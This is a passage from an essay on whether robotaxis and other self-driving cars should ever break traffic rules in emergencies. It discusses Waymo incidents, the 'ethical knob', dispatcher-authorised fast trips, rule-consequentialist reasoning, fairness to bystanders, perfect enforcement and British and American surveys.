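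Waymo's cars sometimes force their way out of danger. In November 2026, one stopped on railway tracks in San Diego as the safety barriers came down. Its two passengers got out, and the empty car then reversed through a barrier, breaking its rear window, Mondo reported. Waymo would not answer questions, so it isn't clear whether the car's planning software or a member of staff chose to reverse. Breaking through a barrier to avoid a train is easy to justify if nobody is on the other side, but the car should not have stopped on the tracks in the first place.

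Another option is to give a person control. Koopman has suggested a team of highly skilled crisis specialists who could take over the driving in an emergency, according to Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo*. If one ride in 100,000 involved an attack (another invented figure), Waymo would have about five a week. A small team could handle that number, but it would have to be on duty day and night and would get little practice. Its members would also have to understand the scene within seconds, over a mobile connection that might fail. Koopman doubts that the industry is ready to say who would be responsible for the team's actions.

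Somebody should at least be able to review the decision later. Watson asked Waymo for the car's video of the attack, but Waymo refused, saying he had given no proper legal justification. The police recorded the incident as malicious mischief and, Barmann reported, couldn't seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo wanted to press charges. If a company let its cars flee from attackers, anyone a car drove at while fleeing would need the footage too.

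### The ethical knob

All these arrangements leave the decision to somebody during the emergency. In 2017, the legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed letting the passenger make part of that decision beforehand. Their ethical knob, mentioned in section 7, would set how much the car favours its passengers over other people in an unavoidable crash. An altruistic setting protects other people first, an impartial one counts everyone equally, and an egoistic one protects the passengers.

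The knob is attractive because human drivers already decide for themselves whether to steer into a wall to spare a pedestrian. If the manufacturer programs every car the same way, it takes that choice from the people whose lives are at stake. With the knob, the passenger also takes on some of the responsibility. As Reed and colleagues describe it, each setting would have its own insurance arrangements, so a passenger who chose the egoistic one might have to pay for the extra danger to others.

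One simple way to program the knob is to give the passenger's interests a weight w between 0 and 1, and everybody else's a weight of 1 − w. The car then breaks a rule for the passenger if:

w × passenger's expected gain > (1 − w) × other people's expected loss

The passenger's setting can change what the car does in a crash. Suppose he has a 50 per cent chance of dying if the car stays in its lane, and swerving would save him but give a cyclist a 40 per cent chance of dying. The car swerves if w, the share of weight the setting gives to the passenger's life rather than the cyclist's, is above about 0.44. An impartial passenger's car, with w at 0.5, therefore swerves and endangers the cyclist, while a moderately altruistic passenger's car stays in its lane.

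In the hospital case, the knob's setting hardly matters. On section 4's original figures, the car would speed for a stroke patient unless he valued strangers' lives more than 2,000 times as highly as his own. The important question is whether he is really having a stroke, and the knob gives no information about that.

Besides the objection in section 7, Reed and colleagues point out that even with the knob, the developer would still have to decide what the car does in each mode. In *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017), Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued that letting people choose their own setting creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which people each do what is best for themselves and all end up worse off. Suppose the egoistic setting cuts its user's yearly risk of death by one in a million but adds a total of three in a million to other people's risk. Each person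 gains by choosing it, but if everybody does, the average person's risk rises by two in a million.

I find that objection the strongest, because the people most affected by the setting never chose it. Higher insurance premiums would discourage some passengers from choosing an egoistic setting, but they would also let richer ones buy safety by putting pedestrians at greater risk. The idea is even odder for a robotaxi, because its setting might change from altruistic to egoistic between one passenger and the next.

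### Making the fast trip lawful

A legislature that wants some robotaxis to exceed the speed limit in emergencies can authorise the trip in advance instead of leaving a company to argue necessity afterwards. Reed and colleagues note that British law already exempts emergency service vehicles from speed limits when used for emergency purposes. A legislature could extend this exemption to a robotaxi carrying a patient on a dispatcher's instruction. The dispatcher would send the car a digitally signed permission that covered one trip, set a maximum speed and expired on arrival. In Germany, a robotaxi's technical supervisor can approve some manoeuvres but cannot authorise the car to exceed the speed limit.

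Authorisation by a dispatcher would make it clear who had decided and on what evidence. It wouldn't make the drive safer, because a robotaxi has no siren and pedestrians wouldn't know the car had permission. The maximum speed would therefore have to be well below an ambulance's. Dispatchers would also rarely approve a trip unless the law protected them if they had acted in good faith and the car hit somebody.

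Signal priority could save as much time as speeding, with less danger. Many cities can already turn traffic lights green for an approaching ambulance, and could do the same for an authorised robotaxi. A robotaxi that avoided ten red lights, with a 20-second wait at each, would save 3.3 minutes, almost exactly what it saves by driving at 70 km/h instead of 50. It would break no rule, and cross traffic would have a red light. The system would need to put ambulances first and resist abuse. In 2005, the United States made it a federal crime to use a transmitter to change traffic lights without authorisation.

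The car could also meet an ambulance. Suppose an ambulance leaves the hospital, 10 km away, at 70 km/h just as the robotaxi sets off towards the hospital at a lawful 50 km/h. They meet after five minutes. If the car had stopped to wait, the ambulance would have taken 8.6 minutes to reach it. If the crew needs four minutes to move the patient and then drives back at 70 km/h, he reaches the hospital after 14 minutes, two minutes later than if the robotaxi had taken him all the way. But he has paramedics and a defibrillator, which can restart a heart, for the last nine of those minutes.

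That trade-off makes sense for the man with chest pain, whose heart might stop at any moment, but not for a patient who needs an operation as soon as possible. A dispatcher can make that judgement, and the robotaxi then only needs a new destination, which Waymo's staff can already give it. But the dispatcher and the company have to reach each other quickly, which was a problem during the San Francisco blackout.

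## Should cars be allowed to break the law at all?

If dispatchers authorised fast trips to hospital, robotaxis could make them without breaking the law. But there is no time to get permission when a car is about to hit somebody, and there may be very little when it is blocking an ambulance. Carmakers therefore have to decide in advance whether a car may ever break a rule without permission.

### The case for never breaking a rule

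The simplest policy is that a self-driving car may never break the law, and one reason for it is predictability. A driver with a green light doesn't slow down to check for cross traffic, because he expects it to stop. Reed and colleagues suggest that if people expect automated cars to always stop at red lights, one that doesn't may be driving without reasonable consideration for others, which is an offence in Britain.

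The effect on other drivers depends on how often cars break the rule. If robotaxis crossed on red every day, drivers would learn to look out for them and lose a little time at every green light. If it happened at only one red light in 100,000, drivers wouldn't change their habits, so the one with the green light would be unprepared. A car that crosses on red to let an ambulance pass therefore has to assume that nobody expects it, and give way to everyone. It can do that at walking pace, but a car rushing to hospital at 70 km/h can't.

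Strict compliance also keeps legislators in control. D'Amato and colleagues argue that a change to the traffic code directly changes how every compliant car drives, while human drivers may ignore it. If a city lowered a limit from 30 to 20 mph, compliant cars would slow to 20. A published exception needn't weaken this control, because legislators can amend the exception too. But legislators lose control if each company writes its own exceptions and keeps them secret.

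Another worry is that manufacturers will treat any tolerance as the new limit. This was raised in the joint consultation on automated vehicles by the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales, described in section 7. British police guidelines focus on drivers who exceed the speed limit by more than 10 per cent plus 2 mph, a threshold of 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. Transport Systems Catapult, a government-backed technology centre, predicted that manufacturers would compete to use all of any such allowance. An automated car could drive at a constant 35 mph in that zone, while a human driver aiming for 30 may drift up to 33.

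That is a good argument against a tolerance that applies on every trip, but a much weaker one against an exception that depends on something neither the company nor its customer can easily cause, such as an ambulance siren. The hospital case falls in between, because a passenger can falsely claim to have chest pain.

The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety, a British charity, told the Commissions that a car should avoid situations where it needs to speed. Good planning will prevent many emergencies, but it won't stop a drunken man from falling off the pavement in front of the car. London's Metropolitan Police wanted cars programmed always to obey the law, leaving any deviation to a person inside who could take over. A robotaxi has no such person, so under that policy it would stay in its lane and hit the man.

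### Exceptions that serve the purpose of the rule

People who favour narrow exceptions argue from the purpose of traffic rules. A solid centre line exists mainly to prevent head-on crashes. If the other lane is empty and a pedestrian is lying in the car's lane, staying behind the line protects nobody and may kill the pedestrian. New York's highest court reasoned similarly in *Tedla*. Prakken goes further, arguing that traffic law and ethics both aim at safety and efficiency and almost never conflict, provided that the law includes court decisions as well as the traffic code.

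D'Amato and colleagues develop this into a view of driving as a social contract. In social contract theory, people's duties come from the terms they accept, or would accept, for living together. On the road, everyone accepts some danger in return for being able to travel, and owes others reasonable care. The terms include the duty of care and the defence of necessity as well as the traffic code, so a car that crosses an empty lane to save somebody keeps the contract even though it breaks a traffic rule.

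The contract also limits what the car may do. A utilitarian, who wants the best total outcome, might program the car to mount the kerb and put one bystander at risk to save two pedestrians. D'Amato and colleagues reject this because the bystander has a right to reasonable care (see section 7). They cite Judith Jarvis Thomson, who borrowed the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's phrase that rights trump utility.

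An advantage of this view is that engineers can rely on law that legislatures and courts have refined over decades, instead of first having to settle an old dispute in moral philosophy. But the law may require too little. If a car's only ethical duty is to do what the law requires, a car that waits at a red light with an ambulance stuck behind it has done nothing wrong, even if the junction was empty and the patient dies. The view also relies on a contract that a child on the pavement never agreed to. It therefore has to be based on what people would accept, and they might accept wider exceptions than the paper allows.

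Another objection is that exceptions that look narrow can go wrong in practice, as Waymo's did when its cars passed stopped school buses, so each exception needs its own evidence. The evidence is good for crossing an empty lane but poor for mounting a kerb at speed. Transport Systems Catapult told the Commissions that in 30 mph zones a swerve would very rarely be the best response, which fits the calculation in section 4. It added that the car's sensors might not detect somebody coming out of a building, and that hitting the kerb could make the car hard to control. Another respondent thought the kerb would probably burst a tyre.

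### Should a car have the same latitude as a careful driver?

Many respondents to the consultation thought a car should have the same options as a human driver. The Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research wanted one set of rules for both, partly because two sets might confuse other road users. On this view, a car should cross the line to avoid a child if a careful driver would.

The Parliamentary Advisory Council also appealed to equal treatment but reached the opposite conclusion about speeding. It argued that human drivers have no right to speed, so it would be unfair to let machines do it. The Council's standard was the law as written, while the other side's was what drivers do and the police tolerate.

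Much of the tolerance for human drivers doesn't apply to automated cars. Phil Goodwin, a transport professor, told the Commissions that this tolerance allows for inaccurate old speedometers and short lapses of attention. Human drivers also escape penalties because usually nobody notices their violations. Reed and colleagues point out that an automated car records its own speed, so the authorities could identify every violation and would have to decide whether to prosecute them all.

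The argument for giving self-driving cars the same freedom as human drivers to break the law is stronger in emergencies, at least if necessity can make breaking the law right rather than merely excuse a driver who panics. But equal freedom could still be wrong where the car and the driver have different abilities. A taxi driver can judge more easily than a car how ill a passenger is, so there is a case for giving the car less freedom to speed to hospital. It might be right to give the car more freedom than a person to swerve, because it can watch every side at once and react sooner.

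The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids have examined how automated cars that follow traffic rules interact with human drivers who bend them. Automated cars accelerate gently, keep their distance and come to a complete stop, while human drivers do whatever is good enough to get them where they are going, which often includes speeding. These differences make it hard for either to predict the other's behavior, and in most of the early collisions a human driver ran into the back of a slow automated car.

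One remedy is software that would break rules in situations where many people do, which an adviser to a Dutch government project called "naughty software". Nyholm and Smids object that cars shouldn't copy human behaviour that is illegal or wrong. They would often prefer to make human driving more like a machine's, for instance by fitting ordinary cars with speed limiters or locks that stop drunk people from driving. They argue that this takes away no legal or moral freedom, because nobody has a right to expose others to such danger. They add that if automated driving proves much safer, people who still drive themselves will have a duty to take extra precautions.

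This argument is persuasive about everyday speeding, but swerving into an empty lane to save someone's life is not a bad habit. Speed limiters also raise the hospital case again for human drivers. A father driving a sick child to the hospital may need to override the limiter. If the law lets him, lawmakers have to explain why a robotaxi carrying the same child should have no override.

### Changing the law instead

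If an exception is right, a legislature could write it into the law. It would then apply to human drivers too, and the public could see who had decided and on what terms. Britain's Parliament could, for instance, permit drivers to mount the kerb at very low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass when the pavement is empty. The Confederation of Passenger Transport, which represents bus and coach operators, suggested a maximum of about 5 km/h.

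The difficulty, as Hart described, is that legislators can't foresee every emergency. The Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart came to the same view after reading the responses. They suggested that regulators set broad principles and discuss particular problems with developers in a standing forum, perhaps with an independent chair, as in Singapore. The forum would also help the public understand when a car may cross a white line or mount the pavement.

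A forum like this could settle common conflicts, such as how to pass a double-parked van, long before a court considered them. One respondent feared regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its regulator. The Commissions' plan for the forum to report to the public would make such influence easier to notice.

Better equipment could also make some exceptions unnecessary. The British motor industry's trade body expected emergency vehicles to send radio warnings directly to other cars, so that a car could pull aside well before an ambulance reached it. Such a warning would not help a car already boxed in at a red light.

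Even a legislature that updates its traffic rules every year will not foresee every emergency. It still has to decide whether, in the emergencies it missed, a car should obey a rule that lawmakers would have waived or break it without a written exception.

### From one decision to a policy

A driver who runs a red light to let an ambulance through decides about one junction, while a company that programs its cars to do so sets a policy for every junction they will reach. Consequentialists, who judge conduct by its results, disagree about how the single decision relates to the general policy. Act consequentialists hold that an act is right if no alternative would have had better results. Rule consequentialists hold that an act is right if it follows the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them.

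These theories can give a human driver different answers. The driver may see that the junction is empty and that crossing on red would help, yet the best general rule may be never to do so, because drivers who trust their own judgement make too many mistakes. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart used the term "rule worship" for obeying a rule when breaking it would clearly do more good.

Most of this disagreement disappears for a programmer, because writing an instruction is an act whose results include everything that happens whenever a car follows it. Both theories therefore require her to compare policies. She still has to decide whether the car should follow a fixed rule or calculate the best result each time.

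A car that decides case by case whether to break the law can act only on estimates of the consequences. Suppose that crossing a solid line to save a few seconds always does one unit of net harm. The software's estimates are right on average, but they vary around the truth in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. In about 16 per cent of cases, it will wrongly estimate that crossing does some good. A car that crosses whenever the estimate is favourable will make a mistake in all those cases, while a car that never crosses will avoid them.

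Suppose instead that crossing would save a pedestrian and do ten units of good. The same errors hardly matter, because the estimate will almost never fall below zero. The programmer can get most of the benefit of both approaches by letting the car cross only when the estimated benefit is more than four units. The car will then cross for nearly every pedestrian, and cross needlessly in about one in 3.5 million of the other cases. In practice, very large software errors are more common than a bell curve would predict. But the example shows why an exception should require a large benefit, not just a positive one.

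Critics of rule consequentialism say that it collapses into act consequentialism, because anyone who wants the best results will keep adding exceptions until the rule covers every case separately. In software, this process has a natural stopping point because each exception has drawbacks. Engineers have to test it, other road users have to cope with it, and it may misfire in a situation nobody tested. A programmer should stop adding exceptions when these drawbacks outweigh the good the next one would do.

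### Putting bystanders at risk for a passenger

A policy with good total results can still be unfair. In section 4, speeding to hospital gave a stroke patient about a week of healthy life and took about four minutes from other people. But those people got nothing in return, and nobody asked for their consent.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a stricter test in 2003, under which exposing somebody to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Ordinary traffic roughly passes this test, because pedestrians face some danger from cars and lorries but also ride in buses and buy food that lorries deliver.

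Whether a hospital exemption passes depends on how often people ride in robotaxis. On section 4's original figures, the gain is more than 2,000 times the loss, so even someone who rode a thousandth as often as average would probably benefit over a lifetime. On the cautious figures for the average stroke patient, the gain is only about six times the loss, so anyone who rode less than a sixth as often as average would lose. People who never use robotaxis would lose on either set of figures, and some of them can't afford the fare. The exemption would be fairer if a dispatcher could also grant it to a human driver taking a neighbour to hospital.

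Some philosophers refuse to add up small harms to different people, as Coca-Vila refuses to add up lives. Their view makes speeding easier to defend. The trip adds about a one in five million chance that somebody will die. If 500 people share that risk equally, each faces an extra one in 2.5 billion chance of dying. The patient may lose his life, so his claim is far stronger than any one of theirs.

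The comparison looks different after a crash has killed one of the 500, who had as strong a claim to live as the patient. A company that makes many such trips has to expect this eventually. At the invented rates in section 9, dispatchers would receive about 5,000 requests a year that had passed the company's check. If they approved them all, the original figures imply one extra death in about a thousand years, while the cautious ones imply about three extra crashes a year. It is hard to object to the policy on behalf of bystanders if the original figures are right, but if the cautious ones are, a city would be entitled to ask what bystanders gain from it.

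When a car swerves, the added risk may fall on one identifiable person. We can't tell a cyclist beside the car that the danger is spread across many people, or that it will probably even out over a lifetime of riding in robotaxis. This is the best reason for D'Amato and colleagues' ban on endangering anyone who wasn't already at risk, though it is much weaker when the added danger is very small.

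### What is lost when nobody can break a law?

Red-light cameras are among the examples of technological enforcement given by Mulligan (2008), in *Perfect Enforcement Of Law*. A camera photographs a driver who goes through on red, but he can still go through if an ambulance is behind him, and contest the fine afterwards. A car that is incapable of crossing on red gives nobody that choice. Edward Cheng, another legal scholar, had distinguished in 2006 between laws that forbid something and laws that change people's surroundings so that it becomes difficult to do. Michael Rich put the general question in the title of a 2013 article, *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*

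A post from Stanford CIS (2010), a centre for internet law, collects several objections to making it impossible to break the law. Jonathan Zittrain warned that perfect enforcement may lock in mistakes in the law. Lawrence Lessig noted that it rules out civil disobedience, so Rosa Parks would never have reached the front of the bus. It could also leave courts with nothing to review, because nobody would have committed an offence. The post also gives the obvious reply that we would probably make murder impossible if we could.

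Civil disobedience is a poor justification for a robotaxi breaking the law, because a robotaxi has no conscience and isn't protesting anything. The objection about courts is more serious. If every car obeyed the apparent meaning of every rule, courts would hear far fewer cases like *Tedla*, *Willer*, *Conway* and *Hardin*, which all clarified the law after somebody did what a rule appeared to forbid. A badly written rule could then stay in force for decades.

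Courts could still review programmed exceptions, but regulators might settle most of them first. Morse (2019) describes automated legal systems, such as those used in tax and banking, as "compliance robots". The content of the law might begin to come from dealings between the government and the firms that make these systems, instead of from cases about individuals. Tesla's rolling stops followed this pattern, since the company disabled them after meeting NHTSA and no driver had to argue in court about what counts as a stop. This was quick and, in that instance, sensible, but it left the pedestrians who use those junctions out of the meetings.

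Guenther, in *Perfect lawmaking and perfect legal compliance*, examines what it would mean for a constitutional democracy if technology eliminated all deviant behaviour. Thomas (2024) argues that the state has a duty not to enforce its laws to the maximum, though other considerations can outweigh this duty. Even if he is right, the duty limits governments, and it doesn't follow that a company may sell cars that break the law, any more than a government's duty to tolerate some speeding gives anybody a right to speed.

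Smith, Michael and Ehsani (2024) use traffic law to ask what ideal enforcement would look like, since automation could greatly increase enforcement. One answer for automated cars would be to program near-perfect obedience in ordinary driving, where violations mostly save time, and allow a few exceptions for emergencies. Courts would then see fewer violations, but those cases would be more likely to raise a real question about the law.

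### What people think

The British consultation collected the most detailed opinions on these questions. Many responses came from companies, charities and lawyers, so they aren't a representative sample of the public. The table uses counts by the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales. It shows only clear support, so the remainder includes respondents who gave no clear view.

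| May an automated car… | Answered | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| mount the pavement for an emergency vehicle? | 124 | 70 (56%) |
| mount it to avoid a collision? | 124 | 64 (52%) |
| mount it to keep traffic moving? | 124 | 46 (37%) |
| exceed the speed limit within accepted tolerances? | 123 | About half |
| edge through pedestrians, with some chance of injury? | 125 | About 30 (24%) |

Slightly more respondents would let a car mount the pavement to make way for an ambulance than to avoid a crash, perhaps because they imagined the car moving slowly. Disabled people may be more wary. In a small poll by Disability Equality Scotland, 28 respondents, or 80 per cent, said a car should never mount the pavement. One asked whether deaf and blind people would know an emergency vehicle was coming.

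About 60 respondents were strongly against letting a car edge through pedestrians, which bears on the escape case. Charles Fox, who studies how pedestrians and automated vehicles interact, argued that a car known to be completely safe would never get anywhere, because people would learn to step in front of it. He therefore wanted the car programmed with a small probability of causing harm. That might deter people who block robotaxis for fun, but it would also threaten anyone who hadn't noticed the car or couldn't move in time. Apollo Vehicle Safety more usefully distinguished creeping forward to encourage people to move, which might be acceptable, from deliberately touching them, which probably never would be.

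In January 2019 the RAC, a British motoring organisation, polled 2,201 motorists about speeding by automated cars. Of these, 85 per cent would let a car exceed the limit for safety, for example to overtake quickly and avoid a collision, and 68 per cent would let it do so to keep traffic flowing. Motorists may be more relaxed about speed than pedestrians are, and the poll covered only speeds within the police tolerance. Driving at 35 mph instead of 30 would save the man with chest pain 1.7 minutes on the six-mile trip to hospital. Some respondents to the consultation proposed a time limit of five or ten seconds, which would make speeding almost useless for him, since driving at 70 km/h instead of 50 for ten seconds saves four seconds.

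Americans seem to hold self-driving cars to stricter standards than human drivers. In *A survey of US public attitudes*, from the Driverless Futures research project, 47 per cent of the 485 respondents agreed that drivers sometimes have to break the rules of the road, and 28 per cent disagreed. But 89 per cent agreed that self-driving vehicles should always follow the rules, so at least 36 per cent must have agreed with both statements. That isn't necessarily inconsistent, since they may trust a person to recognise an exception but doubt that a car can. The survey also found that 65 per cent thought human drivers should have to keep strictly to the rules if enough self-driving vehicles did so.

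The 89 per cent figure is less decisive than it looks because the statement did not mention emergencies. Someone who agreed with it while thinking of ordinary traffic might still want the car to cross a line to avoid a child. The wording also matters a great deal. Robohub's *Should autonomous cars be allowed to speed* reports that only 33 per cent of participants in a 2014 reader poll said an autonomous car should never exceed the speed limit, though these readers chose to take part and were probably keen on robots.

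Other well-known surveys are about who should be hurt, not whether the car may break a rule. In a 2015 online study reported by MIT News, 76 per cent of respondents thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than ten pedestrians. This suggests that people don't automatically put the passenger first, but the hospital case is different because nobody is certain to die on the road. The AA's *Life or death decisions for autonomous vehicles* presented more than 21,000 drivers with a choice between two children in the road and two elderly pedestrians on the pavement, and many said they couldn't decide what the car should do.

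The American survey also asked 454 people to imagine a long journey in a self-driving vehicle that could use their health data to report that they had fallen ill, and perhaps drive them to hospital. Forty per cent were in favour of sharing the data and 38 per cent were against, but the question didn't mention how fast the car would go.
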